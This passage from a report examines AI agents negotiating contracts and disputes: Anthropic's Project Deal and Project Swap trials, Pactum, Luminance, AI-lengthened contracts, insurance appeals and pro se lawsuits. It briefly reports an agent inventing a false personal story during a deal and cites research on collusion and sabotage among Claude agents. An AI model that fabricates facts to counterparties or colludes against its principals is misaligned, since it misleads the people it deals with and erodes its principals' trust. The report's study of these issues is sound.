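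Agents could also compete to influence the named model. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote their three contracts to favor the opposite party, the models' predictions moved, though less than the two researchers thought they should. An agent might therefore add background statements and examples that lead the model to fill a gap in its principal's favor, without mentioning the gap's subject. The other side's agent would have good reason to do the same. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would be a clear case of escalation, with both sides adding text that doesn't increase the joint surplus.

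Model versions are a more practical problem. Under the usual rule for outside documents, a contract that names a standard without a date includes later editions, and Arbel and Hoffman would apply this rule to models. Both sides could then check how a model interprets a silence before signing, and its successor could interpret it differently. The parties can specify one version instead, but the developer may have withdrawn it by the time they need it. This risk is small for a one-year glove contract but serious for a ten-year lease. The parties also have to specify in the clause which tools the model may use, since a model with web access might find news reports about the dispute.

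Consent to a model's reading means little if only one side could afford to test it. A large hospital might run thousands of scenarios through the model while a small supplier ran none, and the supplier would be bound by predictions it had never seen. Arbel and Hoffman leave open who would control the dominant models and what they would charge. Naming several models in the contract would reduce dependence on one company, but the models' errors overlap, so their answers would not be fully independent. The parties would also need a rule for cases where no answer wins a majority, which happened with eight contracts when six models were tested on 119.

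Full delegation makes consent even harder to establish. The agents would run the checks and decide which silences to accept, so a silence could count as endorsed even though nobody at the hospital knew about it. Arbel and Hoffman note that agency law can make a principal responsible for what its agent does, but provides no way to decide what a clause meant to a principal who never read it.

### When one side writes the contract

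Hoffman forecasts that firms will make the grounds for refusing a claim under a consumer contract vaguer and the procedure stricter. This need not conflict with the work on gaps that he co-wrote, because a vague standard is different from a missing term. In the hidden-term experiment, readers were asked what a missing clause said. In a dispute over "reasonable wear and tear", everyone can see the clause, and the result depends on, say, how worn the carpet is, which a model could not determine just by predicting the lease's missing terms.

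A Choice of Model clause would therefore do little to make such standards predictable. A party that wants to keep an argument for later could propose a standard instead of leaving the contract silent. This could happen in negotiated contracts too. If the supplier knows that the named model will interpret a failure to mention strikes against the supplier, it can propose "commercially reasonable efforts" so that the outcome of a dispute depends on the evidence.

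Consumers, too, are unlikely to push back before signing a contract. Hoffman doubts on the podcast that people want to form detailed opinions about terms such as class action waivers in order to instruct an agent, or that firms would negotiate with such agents. He expects the agents to meet later, when a claim goes wrong, and predicts that the resulting arms race will use up resources while only moving money around. Insurers and patients already use AI to write letters to each other. His prediction is therefore about escalation in disputes rather than in negotiation.

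Hoffman's evidence for stricter procedure is thin. He quotes an insurance lawyer who expects courts to dismiss more cases on procedural grounds, because the AI-written filings of people without lawyers rarely mention procedural rules. That weakness may not last, since an agent can find and track notice deadlines. Hoffman thinks help with procedure is probably the greatest benefit AI offers consumers. Courts may also excuse a missed deadline when enforcing it would be unfair, although he notes this mostly helps people who can afford a lawyer to argue the point.

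The vaguer grounds for refusal seem likely to last longer, because a better model can't make up for a missing repair record. Hoffman suggests that legislators or courts could require large landlords to hand over their data on claims and deductions. That would probably help a tenant's agent more than any improvement in how it reads the lease.

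## Field trials and company use

Most of the agents in those experiments bargained over invented goods and disputes, so the outcomes had no real consequences for anyone. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), people handed over their own belongings at prices AI agents had negotiated for them.

### A week on the office marketplace

In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office for a market in second-hand goods. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, what prices they had in mind and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The answers went into a prompt for that person's agent. Each agent had $100 to spend, and participants later received a gift card for that amount, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

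For a week, the agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging system. Software picked agents at random to post an item, make an offer or close a deal, and they bargained in ordinary prose. They couldn't consult their principals once trading began, and no person signed off on any deal. (Anthropic adds that it doesn't think companies should deploy agents this way.)

Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Only one version, an all-Opus market, counted, and participants didn't learn which it was until they had answered a survey about all four. In that version, the agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

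Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for a similar service. But the agents had little information about the people they represented, and one bought a man a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another agent made up a story about having just moved into a new place while arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog. The false story did no harm in an office market, but a glove supplier whose agent invented facts about its stock could face a claim for misrepresentation.

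### What the better model was worth

In the two mixed markets, the same person could have Opus in one and Haiku in the other, which let Anthropic separate the effect of the model from the effect of the goods.

| | With Opus instead of Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more | Yes |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 7 percentage points higher | No |
| Price of the same item, if the seller has Opus | $2.68 higher | Yes |
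| Price of the same item, if the buyer has Opus | $2.45 lower | Yes |

The average item sold for about $20, so having the better model was worth roughly an eighth of the price to a buyer or a seller. Some differences were much larger. A broken folding bike sold for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did, with the same seller and buyer both times. A lab-grown ruby sold for $35 with Haiku, down from an asking price of $40. With Opus, the asking price was $60, and competing buyers pushed it up to $65.

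Anthropic warns that the price effects may be overstated, because the agents chose their own deals and Opus may have been better at finding good ones. Much of its advantage could therefore come from choosing whom to bargain with, which would matter less to a hospital that has already chosen a supplier.

The two price effects almost cancel out, as the contest model predicts. By these estimates, an item costs 23 cents more when Opus sells it to Opus than when Haiku sells it to Haiku.

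Better agents on both sides could still have created more value by finding trades that weaker ones missed. Project Deal can't settle this because it had no market in which everyone used Haiku, but its deal counts offer little evidence for it. The four markets produced 782 deals. The real market, in which everyone used Opus, produced 186, while the other three averaged about 199 each. One of those three also used only Opus, so the comparison is rough. Even so, some of the extra deals that Opus users made in the mixed markets may have been ones that Haiku users would otherwise have made.

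### Losses that nobody noticed

People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice that they were worse off. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku one, a split that could easily be due to chance.

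The survey was so small that it could have missed a modest preference for Opus. Participants also ranked whole bundles of goods, and someone who got the bicycle they wanted may not care about paying three dollars too much for it. But most real customers would find a loss even harder to notice, because they would never see what a different agent could have got them.

People who can't tell that they are losing have less reason to get a better agent. This complicates the case for escalation, which assumes that the side with the weaker agent will upgrade. Competition between agents may therefore waste less money than the contest model predicts, while the side with the better agent keeps its advantage. Michelle Vaccaro, who worked on the MIT negotiation competition, told the Financial Times that strong models could help people who have never been able to afford a representative, but could widen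 the gap if they go mainly to those with the most resources (cited in Colliander, 2026, *AI ska förhandla din lön*).

A company that makes thousands of purchases can compare prices across them, so it would probably notice a weak agent. Bad contract wording would be harder to notice, because a bad clause costs nothing until the event it covers happens. Companies that can't tell how well their agents draft might upgrade them just for fear of falling behind.

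### Telling an agent to be ruthless

Participants in Project Deal chose their agents' negotiating style. One asked for hard bargaining and low opening bids, while another wanted colleagues to think of him as nice. Anthropic had Claude read the participants' interviews and identify those who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Sellers who told their agents to be aggressive got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the instruction did not significantly affect what sellers earned. It also had no significant effect on whether items sold or how much buyers paid.

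People who ask for aggressive bargaining may differ from others in what they sell and how eager they are to sell it, so this result alone is weak evidence that instructions don't matter. Anthropic acknowledges that the result conflicts somewhat with other research. In laboratory experiments, telling an agent to be patient or dominant changed the terms it got.

Project Swap, Anthropic's later trial with books, tested instructions more carefully and involved 201 employees in six offices. According to Colliander, half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half also had to try to get everyone a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving from Haiku to Opus improved results by about 0.12, six times as much. Anthropic ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, which makes this result more reliable than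 the one from Project Deal.

If being ruthless gains so little, principals have less reason to choose the tough agents that theory warns about. But an agent told to be ruthless can still give way when a deal is about to collapse, which Schelling's tough representative has no authority to do. The office agents also had many possible trading partners, so an agent that pushed too hard could lose a trade to a friendlier one. A glove supplier with only one customer can't walk away so easily.

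After a five-minute chat with a participant, each agent ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared its ranking with the participant's own. The agents put 61% of pairs of books in the right order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but says the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their principals. A hospital might therefore gain more by telling its agent which deliveries are urgent and which sanitiser its staff use than by telling it to bargain harder.

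### A market with nothing to draft

Project Deal provides little evidence about contract length. Half the items sold for $12 or less, and the agents mostly had to agree on a price and confirm the trade. Trades this small, such as one for 19 ping-pong balls, don't need a clause about late delivery. The participants were volunteers who worked together, which gave them a reason to be fair that many companies don't have. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The lack of escalation there is therefore not evidence that agents would avoid it in a supply contract.

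The trial is evidence against the fear that agents with opposing interests will argue forever, because its agents closed hundreds of deals in free-form conversation without supervision. It also supports one part of the case for escalation, which is that much of the benefit of a better agent comes from the other side having a worse one.

Every agent in both trials was a version of Claude. Agents from the same developer may agree more easily than agents from rival companies. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its more powerful models get better deals, though it has less to gain from reporting that customers can't tell the difference.

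### Companies with an agent on one side

The best-known corporate example began in 2021, before ChatGPT, when Walmart started using software from the start-up Pactum to negotiate by text chat with small suppliers whose contracts its buyers had no time to negotiate. A 2022 Harvard Business Review article co-written by a Walmart executive describes a pilot in Canada with 89 suppliers. The software reached agreement with 64% of them, cut Walmart's costs by 1.5% on average and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days.

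People negotiated for the suppliers, so only Walmart used an AI agent. The case supports the argument that when bargaining takes less effort, companies can improve deals they would otherwise leave alone. But a discount for Walmart is a loss for the supplier, and paying later doesn't necessarily raise the joint surplus. In the glove example, slower payment cost the supplier far more than the hospital gained. A supplier may agree to such a change only because it is afraid of losing its largest customer.

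Pactum has since adopted large language models. Richard Tromans writes in *Anthropic’s Project Deal*, an article in the trade publication Artificial Lawyer, that Pactum's agent still assists with a negotiation and does not lead it. Dozens of other companies use AI to review contracts, which also leaves people in charge of the bargaining.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that Anthropic processed more contracts as agents spread through the company. This doesn't show whether the terms improved or whether the other parties also used agents.

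The amount of text employees now have to deal with is more relevant to escalation. By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits how much the agents can usefully produce, and employees have responded by building tools to monitor them. All this text comes from the employees' own agents. If suppliers' agents wrote as much, the time spent reading could easily exceed the time saved on drafting, as it did in the contest example where each side had to read the other's pages.

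### Agents on both sides

Companies have documented very few negotiations in which AI agents acted for both sides. In November 2023, the British legal software company Luminance demonstrated two AI systems negotiating a confidentiality agreement. CNBC reported that they finished within minutes and that people were needed only to sign. One system represented Luminance and the other its customer proSapient, but both ran on Luminance's software.

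The demonstration showed that software could negotiate a contract from start to finish. But Luminance picked the document and supplied both agents, and confidentiality agreements are among the easiest contracts to settle. The two sides often want similar protection, and they usually have no price to argue about. A supply contract with penalties for late delivery would have been a harder test.

Two and a half years later, full delegation was still not normal practice. After Project Deal, Artificial Lawyer wrote that contract AI was not yet fully autonomous on both sides of a negotiation. One obstacle is that a company can't automate the whole negotiation if the other side sends a person.

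Tromans expects this to change, starting with relatively simple deals. He imagines company legal departments with dozens of agents for different kinds of contract. Two companies would set matching agents to work, their lawyers would review the result, and a law firm would take over if the deal became too complicated.

He also thinks developers will have to teach agents when to stop, or the agents could get stuck in an endless loop. Human lawyers eventually stop because their clients won't pay for another round, but two agents that cost little to run could keep exchanging drafts long after the changes no longer matter. Tromans recommends clear end points and playbooks, which are lists of the terms a company prefers and the alternatives it will accept. These should help when the two companies' acceptable terms overlap. If the hospital's playbook requires payment after at least 60 days and the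 supplier's allows at most 45, the agents need a rule for handing the disagreement to a person.

Developers are also still learning how agents behave with each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. Agents cooperate efficiently when one can use another like a tool, making a clear request and getting a clear result. They struggle more with long-lived equals that have their own goals, and the agents of a hospital and its supplier fit that description.

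No company seems to have published figures on real business contracts drafted by opposing AI agents. Such figures would need to cover successive drafts, legal costs and later disputes, and some of them would take years to collect.

### Anthropic consults law firms

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how agents should negotiate for people. According to Colliander's summary, the report relied on two people with knowledge of the talks. Anthropic wanted to learn how lawyers press a client's case while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) describes the question as how to defend a client without crushing the other side. The uses under discussion included haggling over goods, customer-service disputes and salary offers. Anthropic declined to comment.

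The Financial Times also reported, citing one person close to the company, that Anthropic had explored asking users to sign a document, much like a power of attorney, confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The company was considering how often an agent should check with its principal, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid".

Each of these choices could affect escalation. A signed mandate would give courts a clearer record of what the principal wanted. It might also help two cooperative agents trust each other if the other side could see it and the principal couldn't change it during the negotiation. Frequent check-ins would let people stop a pointless exchange, but would use up the time that delegation is supposed to save. A suspicious agent might demand a clause against every conceivable trick, and the other side's agent might respond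 with exceptions. An agent that is too trusting could reveal its principal's negotiating limits.

Anthropic can build such choices into its models. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude, is central to training. A default written into the constitution could affect a huge number of negotiations without the parties agreeing to it. However, the constitution applies only to general-access models, and Anthropic says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. The company also acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as intended.

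The small gain from ruthlessness in Project Swap suggests that a considerate default might cost users very little. If so, Anthropic could restrain its agents without driving customers to a competitor. That is less certain for large contracts, where one favourable clause can be worth millions and a customer might switch to a model that negotiates more ruthlessly. Restraint by one developer also would not restrain a rival's agent on the other side, and might make it easier for that agent to win better terms.

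In the Project Swap report, Anthropic's researchers compared AI agents with human representatives who already have legal duties. Colliander gives the example of American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for their clients. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need something like a broker's licensing exam, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client, which would address the main weakness they found in the book market. But a duty to get the best price would push an agent to bargain harder for its client, so regulators would also need rules on how it treats the other side.

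## Reports from lawyers, insurers and courts

Few companies have let AI agents bargain for both sides, but lawyers, patients and people suing without a lawyer already use AI to write to their opponents. Most of them still decide for themselves what to send. Their accounts come from cases with real money at stake, but the cases aren't a random sample. Lawyers mostly see the contracts that cause trouble, and those annoyed by them are more likely to write articles about them. Surveys and court records cover far more people, but they don't separate the effects of AI from other changes since 2022.

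### Drafts that only grow

The most detailed account of longer contracts is *AI Didn't Replace Lawyers. It Gave Us the 48-Page Contract*, by a lawyer at Harris Sliwoski, a firm that handles international deals. In the past year, the lawyer has read well over a hundred contracts that appeared to have been drafted or heavily revised with AI. Clients rarely say they used AI, so the lawyer usually judges from the style. Many of the contracts contradict themselves so badly that the lawyer can't tell what they mean. Before generative AI, the lawyer saw such a contract perhaps once a year.

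The lawyer describes a client with a five-page deal who asks a model what is missing, and the model adds clauses. The client then asks for a safer version, and the model adds more. A few prompts later, the contract is 35 pages long.

In one dispute, an American company had written a 48-page contract for a deal with a German company, when five to seven pages would have been enough. The lawyer, who acted for the German company, had to trace six provisions to answer one basic question. One clause incorporated another that contained an exception, and a third clause seemed to undo that exception, depending on a definition in an unrelated section. The lawyer sent the American company a 20-page letter about the contradictions, and the case settled for a relatively small amount. The lawyer doesn't know how much of the contract AI wrote, so the case provides little evidence about AI. It does show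 a limit of the contest model, in which every page helps the side that writes it, because the extra pages here helped the German company.

Another of the lawyer's cases comes closer to both sides using AI. A client and a Central American company had used AI to draft their agreement together, and when a dispute followed, each was sure it would win. It was unclear which country's law applied, which language version controlled and which court had jurisdiction. In Thompson's model of settlement, people go to court because of this kind of optimism on both sides. Here the lawyers for each side avoided court by explaining the risks to their clients, then spent several weeks working out a settlement.

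AI can also lengthen messages between people on the same side. In *AI Giveth, and AI Taketh Away*, which is partly a joke, a partner at the law firm Edwin Coe complains that clients who used to send two-line emails now send 1,200 words with sub-headings. The partner uses AI to write an equally thorough reply, which the client feeds into another model to produce more questions. The partner and the client want the same deal, so rivalry can't explain the length.

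A simpler explanation fits both accounts, which is that a model asked what is missing from a contract can nearly always find something. The Harris Sliwoski lawyer asks AI what is missing from the firm's own drafts and typically gets six suggestions. Three are worthless, two are ideas the lawyer has already rejected, and the sixth is occasionally worth researching. An experienced lawyer can throw out the other five, but a client who can't tell them apart may add all six. As with merger agreements, clients seldom pay anyone to take the extra clauses out.

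Standard forms should help because both sides already know what is in them, but they save work only if both sides accept them. The Association of National Advertisers published a standard "AI Rider", an attachment to advertising contracts, that runs to more than 3,000 words. Wlach, in *AI Speeds Things Up — for Lawyers to Slow Them Down Again*, argues that existing templates already cover most of it and that the new issues need only a few sentences. But lawyers find it hard to answer "not too much" when executives ask what they are doing about AI. Wlach represents advertising agencies, which are often on the other side of these contracts, and says the agencies' own association would have written a form that favored agencies.

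Impressions like these need page counts to support them, and Coates's counts for merger agreements stop in 2016. On the narrower question of AI terms, Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 technology agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that such terms were rare. The search covered only publicly filed agreements, but its result is hard to reconcile with Wlach's claim that countless organisations have padded their contracts with AI terms.

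### Using AI to save time and cut text

The same Edwin Coe partner says that AI tools save hours every week on reviewing documents and analysing clauses. In Bloomberg Law's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients* (2026), lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright say that clients who pay by the hour are billed less when AI saves time. Law firms have an obvious reason to say this. By contrast, the Harris Sliwoski article cites a Financial Times report that some firms are reconsidering fixed fees because AI-written client emails take so long to work through.

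AI can also shorten what people have to read. *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (Arbel, 2025) describes a test in which language models cut the length of consumer contracts and similar documents by 66.9%, saving readers almost 15 minutes without losing essential information. In another study Arbel cites, GPT-4 spotted legal issues in contracts about as accurately as junior lawyers, and cost 25 cents compared with about $74 for a lawyer.

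These tools reduce the work of reading, which caused most of the damage in the contest example with 5,000-page drafts. But the contract stays as long and as binding as before. A summary of the 48-page contract would also have had to give one of its contradictory readings or state that it had no clear meaning. Readers who rely on summaries also have less reason to insist on a short draft. A negotiator could just as easily ask a model what to delete, but neither the Harris Sliwoski lawyer nor the Edwin Coe partner mentions doing so.

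### Insurance denials and appeals

Health insurance is the clearest case of two sides using AI against each other. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) describes how insurers use AI to deny care and how patients can use it to appeal.

Insurers adopted AI first. UnitedHealth faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, an algorithm used in decisions about post-hospital care for Medicare Advantage patients. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and that in March 2026 a judge ordered the company to hand over documents about the algorithm. Even if the allegation is true, the share of all denials that were wrong could be lower, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

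Most denials go unchallenged. Hoffman cites the law professor Jennifer Oliva, who says there were about 73 million denials under Affordable Care Act (ACA) plans in 2023 and fewer than 1% were appealed. (Hoffman writes 73 million people, but far fewer people had such plans, so the figure is presumably a count of claims.) People report appealing much more often. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) summarises a Commonwealth Fund survey of over 4,500 privately insured adults, in which 21% said that they or a relative had been denied coverage in the past year, and about half of those had appealed. The reported rate is probably higher because people tend to forget small denials.

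Easier appeals could greatly increase the number of denials that insurers reverse. Unell puts the success rate of appeals at about 35% for ACA plans, although Oliva says that a majority succeed. At 35%, an insurer that denies 1,000 claims has to reverse three or four if patients appeal 1% of the denials, and 175 if they appeal half. An increase in appeal letters is not escalation if the letters correct mistakes.

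Hoffman quotes a doctor who uses ChatGPT to write long appeals in order to punish insurers for putting up barriers: "I'm going to make it very time consuming." Companies now sell patients AI-written appeal letters for $40 or $50. One online marketplace sells a $3 insurance appeal template and a $49.99 collection of AI prompts for landlords.

Insurers also use AI to reply. Hoffman's example is Allstate, which is not a health insurer. Its 23,000 claims agents send about 50,000 messages a day. AI now writes nearly all of them, and the agents check the results. Allstate's chief information officer says the old emails were full of jargon and lacked empathy, so the aim was apparently to make messages clearer and more empathetic rather than longer.

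A long appeal puts pressure on an insurer only if a person has to read it. If the insurer's software can read 40 pages in seconds, both sides can keep writing with little effort or expense while the patient waits for treatment. Oliva worries that insurers will have the advantage because they can use past claims to predict which patients won't appeal, or won't live long enough to finish an appeal. A patient's AI has no comparable data.

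Hoffman adds that a well-written legal letter used to show that the sender could afford a lawyer and would probably keep fighting. Now that anyone can produce one, companies look for signs that are harder to fake, such as a complaint to a regulator or an appearance in small claims court. Choi and Triantis's argument about expensive lawsuits is similar, since a threat is informative only if making it takes money or effort.

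### Lawsuits without lawyers

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compares about 2.8 million US federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

| Average new cases per quarter | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff has no lawyer | 4,152 | 6,423 | +55% |
| Plaintiff has a lawyer | 31,654 | 30,637 | −3% |
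| All cases | 36,697 | 37,765 | +3% |

The share of cases brought without a lawyer rose from 11.3% to 16.9%, and reached 22.3% in the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found almost the same increase. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where the plaintiff mainly has to give a clear account of what happened. There was no increase in patent and securities fraud cases.

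Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the increase began in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that rising household debt and weaker federal enforcement could also explain it. Cohen-Sasson's figures partly support this, because the share had already reached 13.1% in the last four quarters before ChatGPT. But it then rose about three percentage points a year, compared with less than a tenth of a point a year over the whole earlier period.

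Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The Georgetown critique points out that the published test of the detector did not include legal writing, but Shah and Levy's sample included 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, and the detector wrongly flagged only one. It may miss AI text that people have reworded, in which case 18% is too low. So people do use AI to write complaints, but some of them would have sued anyway.

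Courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged as probably AI-written, compared with 53.6% of the others, even though the flagged complaints contained more legal citations. As with the 48-page contract, a person who relies on professional-looking text may not notice that their case is weak.

Opponents have to read all of these filings, including those without merit. Lawyers told Futurism that large numbers of AI-written motions had raised some clients' bills from a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands. By mid-2025, cases without lawyers were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI, according to Shah and Levy. A docket entry records a motion, response, order or hearing. Part of the increase comes from the larger number of cases.

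The figure for cases with lawyers is more relevant to negotiations where both sides use AI agents, because both sides in those cases can afford good tools. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* reports from the same study that entries per case rose by 23%. An arms race would produce such a rise, but the count doesn't show whether either side was responding to the other, or whether AI wrote any of the entries. The extra activity did not shorten the cases Shah and Levy studied. Law360's *AI Speeds Up Litigation Tasks But Not Overall Pace Of Cases* (2026) also finds that lawyers work faster with AI but their cases take as long as before.

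Arbel expects a much larger increase, with litigation growing two- to fivefold. Curl and colleagues, who cite this forecast, call it very rough but conservative. Arbel reasons that people leave about 120 million legal problems unresolved every year, often because they don't realise they have a legal claim. He argues that a chatbot can help them recognise one, identify who is responsible and write the complaint. A 3% rise in federal cases is far below his forecast. But state and local courts handle more than 90% of civil litigation, and Shah and Levy think the effect there is probably larger, because those courts have lower fees and simpler rules.

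Judges have mostly responded by punishing misuse. A database of rulings that found improper use of AI recorded 52 in February 2026, up from two a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* describes more than a dozen lawsuits against employers in which judges warned or penalised people for citing invented or misstated cases. It also quotes an observer who has seen pleadings improve.

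Arbel fears that courts will make it harder to sue, as they have after earlier surges in lawsuits. In 2007 and 2009, for example, the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to give more convincing facts at the start of a case, largely because discovery had become expensive. Studies found that this had little effect on filings, except those by people without lawyers. Arbel would rather have courts use AI to process cases faster. Brazil may be the furthest along in automating litigation. Chambers' *The AI Arms Race in the Courts* reports that companies there already answer automated consumer claims with automated responses.

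### How often both sides have AI

Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) found that 40% of respondents in 27 countries worked in offices that used AI, up from 22% a year earlier. Thompson attributes these figures to attorneys, but they also cover tax, risk and government staff. Among lawyers alone, the latest figure was 41% in law firms and 47% in companies' legal departments. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers, drew the 1,514 respondents from its own lists and excluded people unfamiliar with AI, so the true rates are probably lower.

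About half of the legal professionals who used generative AI drafted contracts with it. But only 15% of all respondents said their organisation used agentic AI, meaning systems that complete multi-step tasks on their own. At that rate, both sides would have such a system in about 2% of deals between randomly paired organisations. That figure overstates how often agents negotiate with each other, because negotiation was not among the five most common uses.
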